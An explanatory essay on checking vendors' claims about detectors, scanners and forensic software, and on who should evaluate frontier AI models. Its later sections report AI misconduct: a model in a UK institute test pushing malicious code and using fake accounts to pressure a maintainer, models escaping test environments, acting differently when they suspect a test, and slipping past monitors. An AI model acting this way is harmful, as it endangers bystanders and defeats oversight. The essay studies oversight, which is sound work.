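The false positive rates that vendors report for their own tools differ by a factor of 100. Pangram gives its own rate as 0.01% and GPTZero's as 1%, citing GPTZero's blog. These rates are hard to compare because the two companies measured them on different texts, and GPTZero's later re-run put both products at 0.05%. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which many universities use, claims a rate of less than 1% for whole documents and less than 4% for sentences. At a sentence rate of 4%, a 50-sentence essay that a student wrote without AI would have two wrongly highlighted sentences on average.

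Even Pangram's rate could lead to many false accusations. Requarth relays a calculation by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who assumed that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and that instructors check them all. At one error in 10,000, about 5% to 10% of students would be falsely flagged at least once. The calculation treats errors as independent. If they fall mostly on students with a certain writing style, fewer students will be affected, but some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

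Requarth first argued that detectors were suitable only for studying large groups of texts. After an argument with Pangram's chief executive, he consulted independent computer scientists and corrected himself, writing that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text. He still objected to the chief executive's habit of publicly accusing individual journalists based on his own product's results. In its 2024 technical report, the company had warned against using the detector as the sole judge of academic integrity.

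The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written on average, and that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When the researchers used ChatGPT to improve the wording, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

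GPTZero calls this bias an "outdated narrative". The study's age is a fair objection, and *Who Wrote This?* also warns that the findings may not apply to current detectors. But a vendor needs new evidence to show that the problem has gone away. The 91 essays have been public for years, so a detector could have been trained on them. Even a perfect score on 91 essays would support only the claim that its false positive rate is below about 3%.

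More recent work suggests that writing style still affects the scores of at least some detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares the scores that 13 detectors gave 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. A change in score does not necessarily lead to a false accusation, because both versions may fall on the same side of the threshold.

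Critics can also exaggerate detectors' errors if they are unsure who wrote the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of a set of original texts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The paper rightly does not call these false positives, since some of the writers may have used AI. Mixed authorship causes a similar problem. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rises about tenfold if low-confidence verdicts and "mixed" labels count as accusations. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes an outside test of Turnitin on 81 essays, which suggested that the tool overstated light use of AI and understated heavy use.

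Outsiders can test some vendors' tools more easily than others. GPTZero praises Pangram and Originality.ai for offering evaluators an API and complains that Turnitin does not. GPTZero competes with Turnitin, but the complaint is reasonable, because a university can't easily check Turnitin's "less than 1%" claim without a way to submit thousands of essays.

### Workado's 98%

False accuracy claims can break the law. Workado advertised its AI text detector as 98% accurate, but in April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The company had said it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work only on academic writing.

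A detector could be very accurate on academic abstracts and still fail on blog posts, so the main fault may have been applying a result from one kind of text to all others. The National Law Review quotes the FTC's allegation that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison makes sense if the test had about as many human texts as AI texts.

The FTC approved a final order in August 2025 that bars Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reports that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing but must keep its test data and write to its customers about the settlement. The duty to keep test data could be especially useful because it lets a regulator see which texts and threshold produced an advertised number.

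### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. It claimed that they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC challenged these claims in November 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the agency said the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and had raised many false alarms.

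Weapons scanners in schools have an extreme base rate problem because almost everyone they scan is unarmed. If a scanner wrongly stops 5% of 2,000 pupils, staff have to search 100 of them every morning. Staff may then lower the sensitivity to keep the line moving, and the scanner will miss more knives. Claims that a scanner finds weapons and rarely stops innocent people are therefore useful only if both hold at the same setting.

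Evolv had also relied on outside testing by a sports security center at the University of Southern Mississippi. In 2022, the BBC reported that a private version of the center's report recorded the scanner missing large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The public version omitted this result, which was the one a school most needed. IPVM, a security-equipment trade publication, alleged that Evolv had influenced the public version. The later settlement did not establish whether it had. If it had, customers were reading a report published under a university's name that the vendor had helped to shape.

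The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC also barred Evolv from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing", which covers claims about other people's tests as well as its own. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing, according to the BBC.

### Amazon, the ACLU and the 80% threshold

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of face recognition, tested Amazon's Rekognition software by comparing photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports the results.

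The ACLU's test used Amazon's default threshold, which reported a match if the software's confidence was at least 80%. Amazon told BuzzFeed that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that it guided police to use at least 95%. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Amazon manager Matt Wood soon afterwards gave the recommended level for police as 99%. Amazon ran its own test at 99%, with a different and larger set of faces, and said it found no false matches.

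The ACLU answered that Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold for verifying users by their faces. The ACLU also pointed to a 2017 blog post in which Amazon and a sheriff's office in Oregon explained how to search arrest photographs using an 85% threshold. Although Amazon was right that 80% was too low for police work, it had chosen that default and had helped publish instructions for police with a threshold well below the one it now recommended. In 2019, the same sheriff's office told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

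The two sides argued over false matches, but neither reported how many real matches the software would miss at each setting. A 99% threshold can eliminate false matches and still be useless if it also rejects most photographs of the right person.

The size of the database matters too. The ACLU's test compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 faces, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. It wrongly matched 28 members, which is 5% of Congress but about one false match per 480,000 comparisons. A company could honestly advertise the second figure, but a person whose face the police search against a large database should care more about the first.

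### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids much of this argument in its ongoing tests of face recognition software. Developers send NIST their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers with photographs the developers have not seen. It sets each program's threshold to give a fixed false match rate, such as one in a million comparisons, and reports how many true matches the program misses. It also publishes the trade-off between these two errors at other thresholds, so a police force and a phone maker can each look up the threshold that suits them.

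A developer therefore can't complain that NIST picked an unfair threshold, or gain by submitting a program with a cautious default. It also can't train on the photographs, because they stay secret. But someone still has to choose a threshold when the program is used in practice, and a single threshold may not work equally well for everyone. In 2019, NIST found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others.

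The tests also cover only what developers submit. Amazon did not take part in the 2019 study, saying that Rekognition, which runs on Amazon's servers, was not suited to NIST's format. A developer can submit a program that differs from the one it sells, so a buyer needs to ask whether the two programs are the same.

### Forensic software and the advisers' demand

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, argued that developers' own tests were not enough for software used in criminal trials to analyze mixtures of DNA from several people. These programs estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed DNA than if he had not. In one New York murder case that year, STRmix linked the suspect to the evidence, while its rival TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result.

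CSIDDS's *PCAST report raises questions about validity of forensic sciences in criminal courts* (2016) recounts that PCAST considered these programs promising but not yet sufficiently validated. PCAST's remedy, as quoted by the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences, was studies by "multiple groups, not associated with the software developers". Those groups should test the programs on a wide range of mixtures and find out where they stop working, for example as the number of contributors rises. PCAST did not accuse the developers of dishonesty and accepted that they should test their own methods, but it thought scientific validity also required evidence from people who had not invented them.

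STRmix's developers welcomed PCAST's support for this kind of software and replied that they were leading researchers whose work was extensive. Perlin, the chief scientist of the company behind TrueAllele, sent PCAST a list of peer-reviewed validation papers. Careful studies are evidence, and peer review can catch errors in them, but they do not fully answer PCAST because a developer who chooses the mixtures for every study may never try the ones on which the program fails.

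The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories in turn accused PCAST of bias, objecting that the working group's writer had previously argued that DNA databases violated civil liberties. Her views were fair to mention, but they had no bearing on whether outside groups had tested the software on enough mixtures.

In 2018, STRmix's developers and 31 forensic laboratories published a more substantial reply. The laboratories had tested the program on 2,825 DNA mixtures from known people, so they could check its results. This was much better evidence than a study on samples the developers had picked themselves, but it did not quite meet PCAST's standard because the laboratories used STRmix in their own work and the developers helped write the paper.

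## Who is independent enough to validate safety claims about advanced models?

Forensic laboratories could test STRmix on DNA from known people, but a developer's claim that an advanced model is safe is much harder to check. Much of the evidence is inside the company, in records of the model's behavior during training and in the systems that monitor it, so the people who can see the most evidence usually have the closest ties to the developer.

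Nobody currently has both full access and full independence. A nonprofit evaluator that works inside the company and controls its own report probably comes closest, but the developer still decides whether to let it in.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Money | Control of the report | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Fullest | Deep knowledge of their own models | Salaries, often shares | Developer | Careers and launch dates |
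| Hired testers | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, often specialized | Developer's fee | Depends on the contract | The next contract |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | From a customer's access to an employee's | High, but few staff | Mostly donations in METR's case | Usually the evaluator, subject to redactions | Future access, donors, job offers |
| Government institutes | Often unreleased models, by agreement | High, especially in security | Taxes | Government | Ministers and future access |
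| Rival developers | Usually a customer's | Very high | Gain if the product looks bad | Rival | Competition and retaliation |
| Academics | Usually a customer's | Broad, but weaker on internal systems | Grants, some from industry | Academics | Publication and future access |

The best validator depends on the claim. Academics can check how often a released chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't check whether a company notices when its AI agents misbehave. Independence is not enough if the test is poor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence.

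Outside evaluators can report unfavorable findings. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem. The company deserves credit for publishing the advice, but readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic for evidence that the fix had worked.

An evaluator can be independent in one project but not in the next, so Adan and colleagues examine the arrangement as well as the organization. They ask who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls the computers and the model, how long access lasts, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. They apply these questions to Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long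 it lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A government institute in that position has little chance to follow up on a worrying result.

### What the independence standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

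In September 2026, after several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Charnock and colleagues made similar but more detailed recommendations that month:

| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Business ties | No ownership or governance by frontier developers, and no other significant business with them | No significant commercial ties to the developer |
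| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None that depends on the findings |
| Staff | Disclose and reduce conflicts | Disclose and manage conflicts; consider rotating staff and making them wait before joining the developer or a competitor |
| Report | Evaluator has full editorial control; developer has limited time to redact sensitive details | The same, with a detailed report at least quarterly and a statement of whether redactions affect the conclusions |
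| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Equivalent to that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | A contractual promise not to sue over agreed work, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Unresolved concerns | Direct contact with the company's board | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

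The agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the paper and signed the letter, and the paper cites the letter for its minimum conditions. Several other signatories run organizations that evaluate AI and could get more work if every developer had to host evaluators. The conditions are mostly sensible, but a developer could fairly point out that evaluators wrote many of them.

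Bak-Coleman (2026), writing from outside the industry in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. The checklist has no specific question about someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

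This gap has already appeared in METR's evaluations. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before the company went public in November 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was literally correct. METR did disclose the talks elsewhere, which is how Bak-Coleman found them. He also reports that a METR evaluation of OpenAI credits a researcher who had recently left the company, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his former job.

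AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers both cases, but a specific question is harder to overlook and would take little effort to add.

Investment from a competitor can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded evaluators, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from the work. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines, under which panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

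Excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would probably go too far. Charnock and colleagues note that few people have the expertise to do this work, and many of them have worked for or with a developer. They suggest borrowing from bank supervision, where certain senior US examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. A waiting period reduces the temptation to write a lenient report in hope of a job, though it may also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

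### Where developers and evaluators disagree

Developers and evaluators now agree that outsiders should look inside the companies, but they disagree about how much control the outsiders should have.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". Under this approach, the developer is the main judge and outside help is optional. In their letter, the evaluators ask every developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to host outsiders and let them examine training, incidents and company practices as well as the finished model.

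Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies had announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025 under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, so it could satisfy Anthropic's test, but the partnership would be hard to reconcile with the letter's ban on "other significant commercial business".

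The proposals also differ on redactions. The letter would let developers protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers also remove "commercially sensitive" material, though not findings that are merely unfavorable. That distinction may be hard to apply, because a weakness that would put off a large customer, for example, is both unfavorable and commercially sensitive.

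The agreements so far have given developers more control than either proposal would. In METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its May 2026 report on risks at four companies, but it removed some supporting context without marking every omission. Charnock and colleagues describe an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. They recognize that the clause could encourage developers to take part but also hide adverse results, and they recommend guarantees against blocking.

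### Political and ideological conflicts

Some of the best-known evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked evaluators over these ties.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the movement's funding and former AI company employees through the forum's twelve member organizations. Bak-Coleman is not neutral either, since he dismisses people who claim AI will destroy humanity as cranks, but the funding ties are real. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.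 None of its revenue came directly from developers.

These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who fears a catastrophe may see danger in a harmless result, but may also trust Anthropic too much because they share its staff's worries, or because donors who hold its shares have more to give when the company does well. Donors may equally want the harshest possible scrutiny of their employer. Readers can't tell from the percentages which of these is true, but the percentages give them a reason to compare Transluce's reports on Anthropic with those of evaluators who have other donors.

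Independent verification organizations are licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements, and several US states have passed laws about them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns of both "industry and ideological capture". Kalkar and colleagues think plans for these bodies focus too much on catastrophes and the largest developers, and neglect everyday harms in places such as hiring.

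Their main remedy is to have lawmakers decide which risks are serious enough to need outside verification, and to have evaluators only check a particular system against the requirements. An evaluator who thinks biological weapons matter more than unfair hiring could then do less to impose that view on others. Ideology could still affect which test questions evaluators choose and how they interpret a borderline result. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the question, because two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could benefit from a broader remit.

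Government evaluators answer to politicians. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The findings may well have been correct, but the center's staff would have found it harder to publish the opposite result. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, so it now tests Anthropic's models while also working with the company as a partner.

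### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models that summer. Each company tested the other's models through an API, much as a customer would, without receiving the models themselves. Each also relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

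Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, which was trained to reason before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own Claude models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but prompts meant to bypass their safety training worked more easily on them than on o3. In a test of factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but made more false statements.

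A rival developer's priorities can influence how it ranks models. Suppose that on 100 hard questions, one model declines 70, gets 20 right and gets 10 wrong, while another declines 5, gets 50 right and gets 45 wrong. The second model gives more than twice as many right answers but also more than four times as many wrong ones, so each developer could honestly call its own model better.

A rival has the expertise and the motive to find flaws, as in the dispute over the Grok 3 chart, and it brings tests that the other developer has not used in training. But those tests may suit the rival's own models. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, for example, it used Claude models to hold many of the test conversations and to judge them, so some of the scores could reflect Claude's standards for good behavior. Both companies cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Anthropic's praise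 for OpenAI's o3 is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

Reciprocity may also soften the reports, because a company awaiting results on its own models has a reason not to embarrass the other side. Each company's access to the other's models also depends on their wider relationship. At the start of that August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

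The results also came too late to influence the release of any model in the exchange, since all of them were already on the market. By publication, both companies had released newer flagship models. Although an exchange like this can reveal flaws, it can't show that an unreleased model is safe.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Government testing can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

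Both organizations published investigations in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario with some changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When the researchers asked separately, the model's answers often described such an attack as harmful. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the attacks, though the model may not have treated what the researchers told it about the target as true.

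Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* focuses on the model's conduct, which it calls "a severe form of dishonesty". Both investigations therefore found fault with the model, not only with the test.

Each side also had a conflict of interest. The institute had chosen to configure the test with a live internet connection, and a report about the model's failings drew attention away from that choice. It also needs Anthropic's cooperation to test future models without safeguards. Anthropic had an incentive to blame the configuration instead, because that would suggest its customers had little to worry about. This makes its harsh description of its own model more convincing, although a company that advertises its concern for safety can also gain from sounding frank.

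The configuration explains only part of what happened. Internet access let the model reach a real person, and the missing safeguards may explain why nothing stopped it, but neither was an instruction to deceive anyone. An evaluator who wants to know what a model will attempt has good reason to switch the safeguards off, but the result can't show how often customers would see the same behavior. Wanting to know what a model will attempt also doesn't excuse testing it where a bystander could get hurt.

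The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. That is encouraging for Anthropic only if the models also behave better when they don't suspect a test. Suppose an old model attacks in 50 of 100 runs and a new one in 20. If the new model says it is being tested in 60 runs and never attacks in those, all 20 attacks come from the other 40, where its attack rate is still 50%. Reporting the two groups separately would be much more informative than a single rate, although the comparison would be imperfect because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

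Developers' containment has failed too, so the incident is not a good argument for leaving such tests to them. Charnock and colleagues cite three cases in which Anthropic's models got out of misconfigured test environments and into other organizations' systems, and a similar case at Meta. A better lesson is that neither the institute nor Anthropic should have had the final word on the incident. An investigator with no part in the test could have examined the institute's choice of configuration and Anthropic's training of the model together.

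### Reviewing the developer's argument

An outsider can also review the developer's argument for why a model is safe, without repeating its tests. Anthropic sets out such arguments in risk reports. Its pilot report, published in October 2025, put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team that challenges the company's safety work reviewed the report, as did METR. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with every part of the argument. Anthropic says METR has carried out several such reviews over the past year.

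The reviewer checks whether each claim has enough evidence and whether the conclusion follows. Suppose a developer argues that serious harm requires three failures: the model has harmful aims that testing missed, the monitoring system misses its actions, and staff fail to limit the damage. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the combined risk is 0.1%. But a model that can fool the tests may well fool the monitor too, and a reviewer can spot this problem without using the model. If those two failures always occur together, the risk is 1%, ten times higher.

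This kind of review suits safety claims because many depend on judgment. Re-running Anthropic's tests of AI research ability would not have settled whether Claude Opus 4.6 was below the next danger level, but a reviewer could have asked whether a survey of 16 employees was good enough evidence.

But a reviewer who only reads documents may not discover that a claim in them is false. During a visit to Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could disguise the source of an AI agent's activity and let it bypass the monitoring system. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The engineers who wrote the monitoring system had apparently missed it, so even a careful written account of the system would probably have left it out.

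The developer's tests can fail too. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude to seek rewards in harmful ways, which gave the company a known bad case for calibrating its tests. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in this version, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. If a risk report relies on clean results from such tests, the reviewer should ask how many known bad models the tests have caught.

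A review is therefore more convincing if the reviewer can pick some claims and test them directly. METR partly did this for its May 2026 report, which combined findings from its visit to Anthropic with four developers' answers to a questionnaire METR had designed. The answers included information missing from the companies' public documents, but outsiders still can't tell what the companies left out.

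### The case for leaving validation with developers

Developers have three good arguments for validating their own safety claims. Their staff know the systems better than outsiders do, they can investigate a problem the day it appears, and each outsider with deep access adds to the risk of leaked secrets or lost passwords. Developers are also harmed when things go wrong. OpenAI, for example, said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

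The argument from knowledge is strong, but it mostly supports giving outsiders better access. METR's short visit to Anthropic, after all, turned up weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed. Much of the staff's knowledge is unwritten, so evaluators also need to be able to talk to employees freely. (The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make such conversations harder.)

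Speed favors developers when an evaluator has to negotiate access for each new model, but it matters less when the evaluator is already on site. During METR's visit, Anthropic learned of a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored and fixed it within 24 hours. OpenAI, by contrast, first planned two days of visits for the Hugging Face investigation, then agreed to six when METR and Redwood Research needed to clear up questions about the data.

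Security is the most serious of the three arguments, but a developer can reduce the risk by having outsiders work in its offices and on its computers. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Brundage et al. (2026) point out that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

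Developers should still run most of the tests. There are too few qualified outsiders to repeat them all, and the Hugging Face investigation was so large that METR and Redwood Research had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But a developer that has spent heavily on a model should not be the only judge of whether the results are good enough to release it. The losses the company would suffer from an accident give it a reason to be careful, but they don't include most of the harm to others.

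## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

AI developers usually choose and pay the outside evaluators of their products. This gives even a competent and honest evaluator a reason to please the developer.

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India. False reports fell by about 80% when factories could no longer choose and pay their own auditors and others began checking the auditors' work. None of the main AI safety laws stops developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

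### How it goes wrong without a bribe

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year to test its models, and the evaluator finds a weakness that it could fairly call either "serious" or "moderate". If it writes "serious", the developer may hire someone else next year. The evaluator has staff to pay, so it has a reason to write "moderate" even if the developer never mentions the contract. A ban on paying for favorable results doesn't help much, because the developer can still reward the evaluator by renewing the contract.

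Letting developers choose their evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. For example, three evaluators who differ only in strictness might approve 40, 50 and 60 of the same 100 borderline products. If a public body assigned the evaluators at random, they would approve 50 on average. If every developer hired the most lenient one, it would approve 60, and the other two might go out of business.

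Credit ratings are the best-known example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount in their paper on independent verification organizations. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

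Later research supports the suspicion that the payment model mattered. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The factories hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state regulator that changed this arrangement.

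Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

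The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
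- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Those plants' auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. In the repeat measurements, 59% did.

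| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

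The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

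Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomized. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat measurements. Without those measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor to be lenient.

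### What would work for AI?

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer should be the easiest part to copy, since a public body can assign evaluators to AI models as well as to industrial plants. But random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year. Perhaps two or three organizations could competently test whether a new model would sabotage its developer's research, and one of them may have a conflict of interest. With so few candidates, the developer could stay on good terms with all of them.

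Repeating the measurements is harder in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, the second team went to the same pipe and used the same method. An AI evaluator who spends a month inside a company interviews staff and follows up on unexpected findings, while the company keeps changing its systems. A second evaluator might reach a different conclusion even if neither made a mistake.

But some of the work can be repeated. A second team could re-run a random fifth of the automated tests on a stored copy of the model, or regrade a sample of its answers. For work that can't be repeated, an oversight body could copy some forensic testing schemes, which slip samples with known answers into a laboratory's ordinary workload. Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing this with AI evaluators. For example, a company could plant a flaw in a copy of its monitoring system to see whether the evaluator finds it.

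Paying evaluators for accuracy makes sense only for work that somebody can check in this way. A bonus for each flaw found would give them a reason to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues rule out such bonuses, as well as bonuses for favorable findings.

The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had ordered utilities cut off at about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. Honest reports about AI models may change developers' behavior much less if no authority can impose comparable penalties.

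### Six ways to pay

Who pays and who chooses are separate decisions. Britain's financial regulator, for instance, can order an outside review of a bank and choose the reviewer itself, while the bank pays the bill. The main options for AI each have a different weakness:

| Who pays | Who chooses | Similar arrangement elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Credit ratings before 2008 | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
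| Developer | Regulator or other outside body | British reviews of financial firms | The developer can still dispute the bill, delay access or offer other work |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | Independent fund | US drug companies' fees for the review of new medicines | It needs a law, and a few large companies may supply most of the money |
| Taxpayers | Government | Government AI institutes | Budgets and priorities change with the government, and public salaries may be too low |
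| Donors | Evaluator or donor | Nonprofit AI evaluators | Donors' views and investments can influence what evaluators test, and the money can stop |
| Insurer | Insurer | Crash tests funded by American car insurers | The insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover |

An insurer has a good reason to want accurate tests because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it can exclude catastrophes from the policy, which removes its financial reason to test for them. It may also prefer not to lose a large customer to a less demanding competitor.

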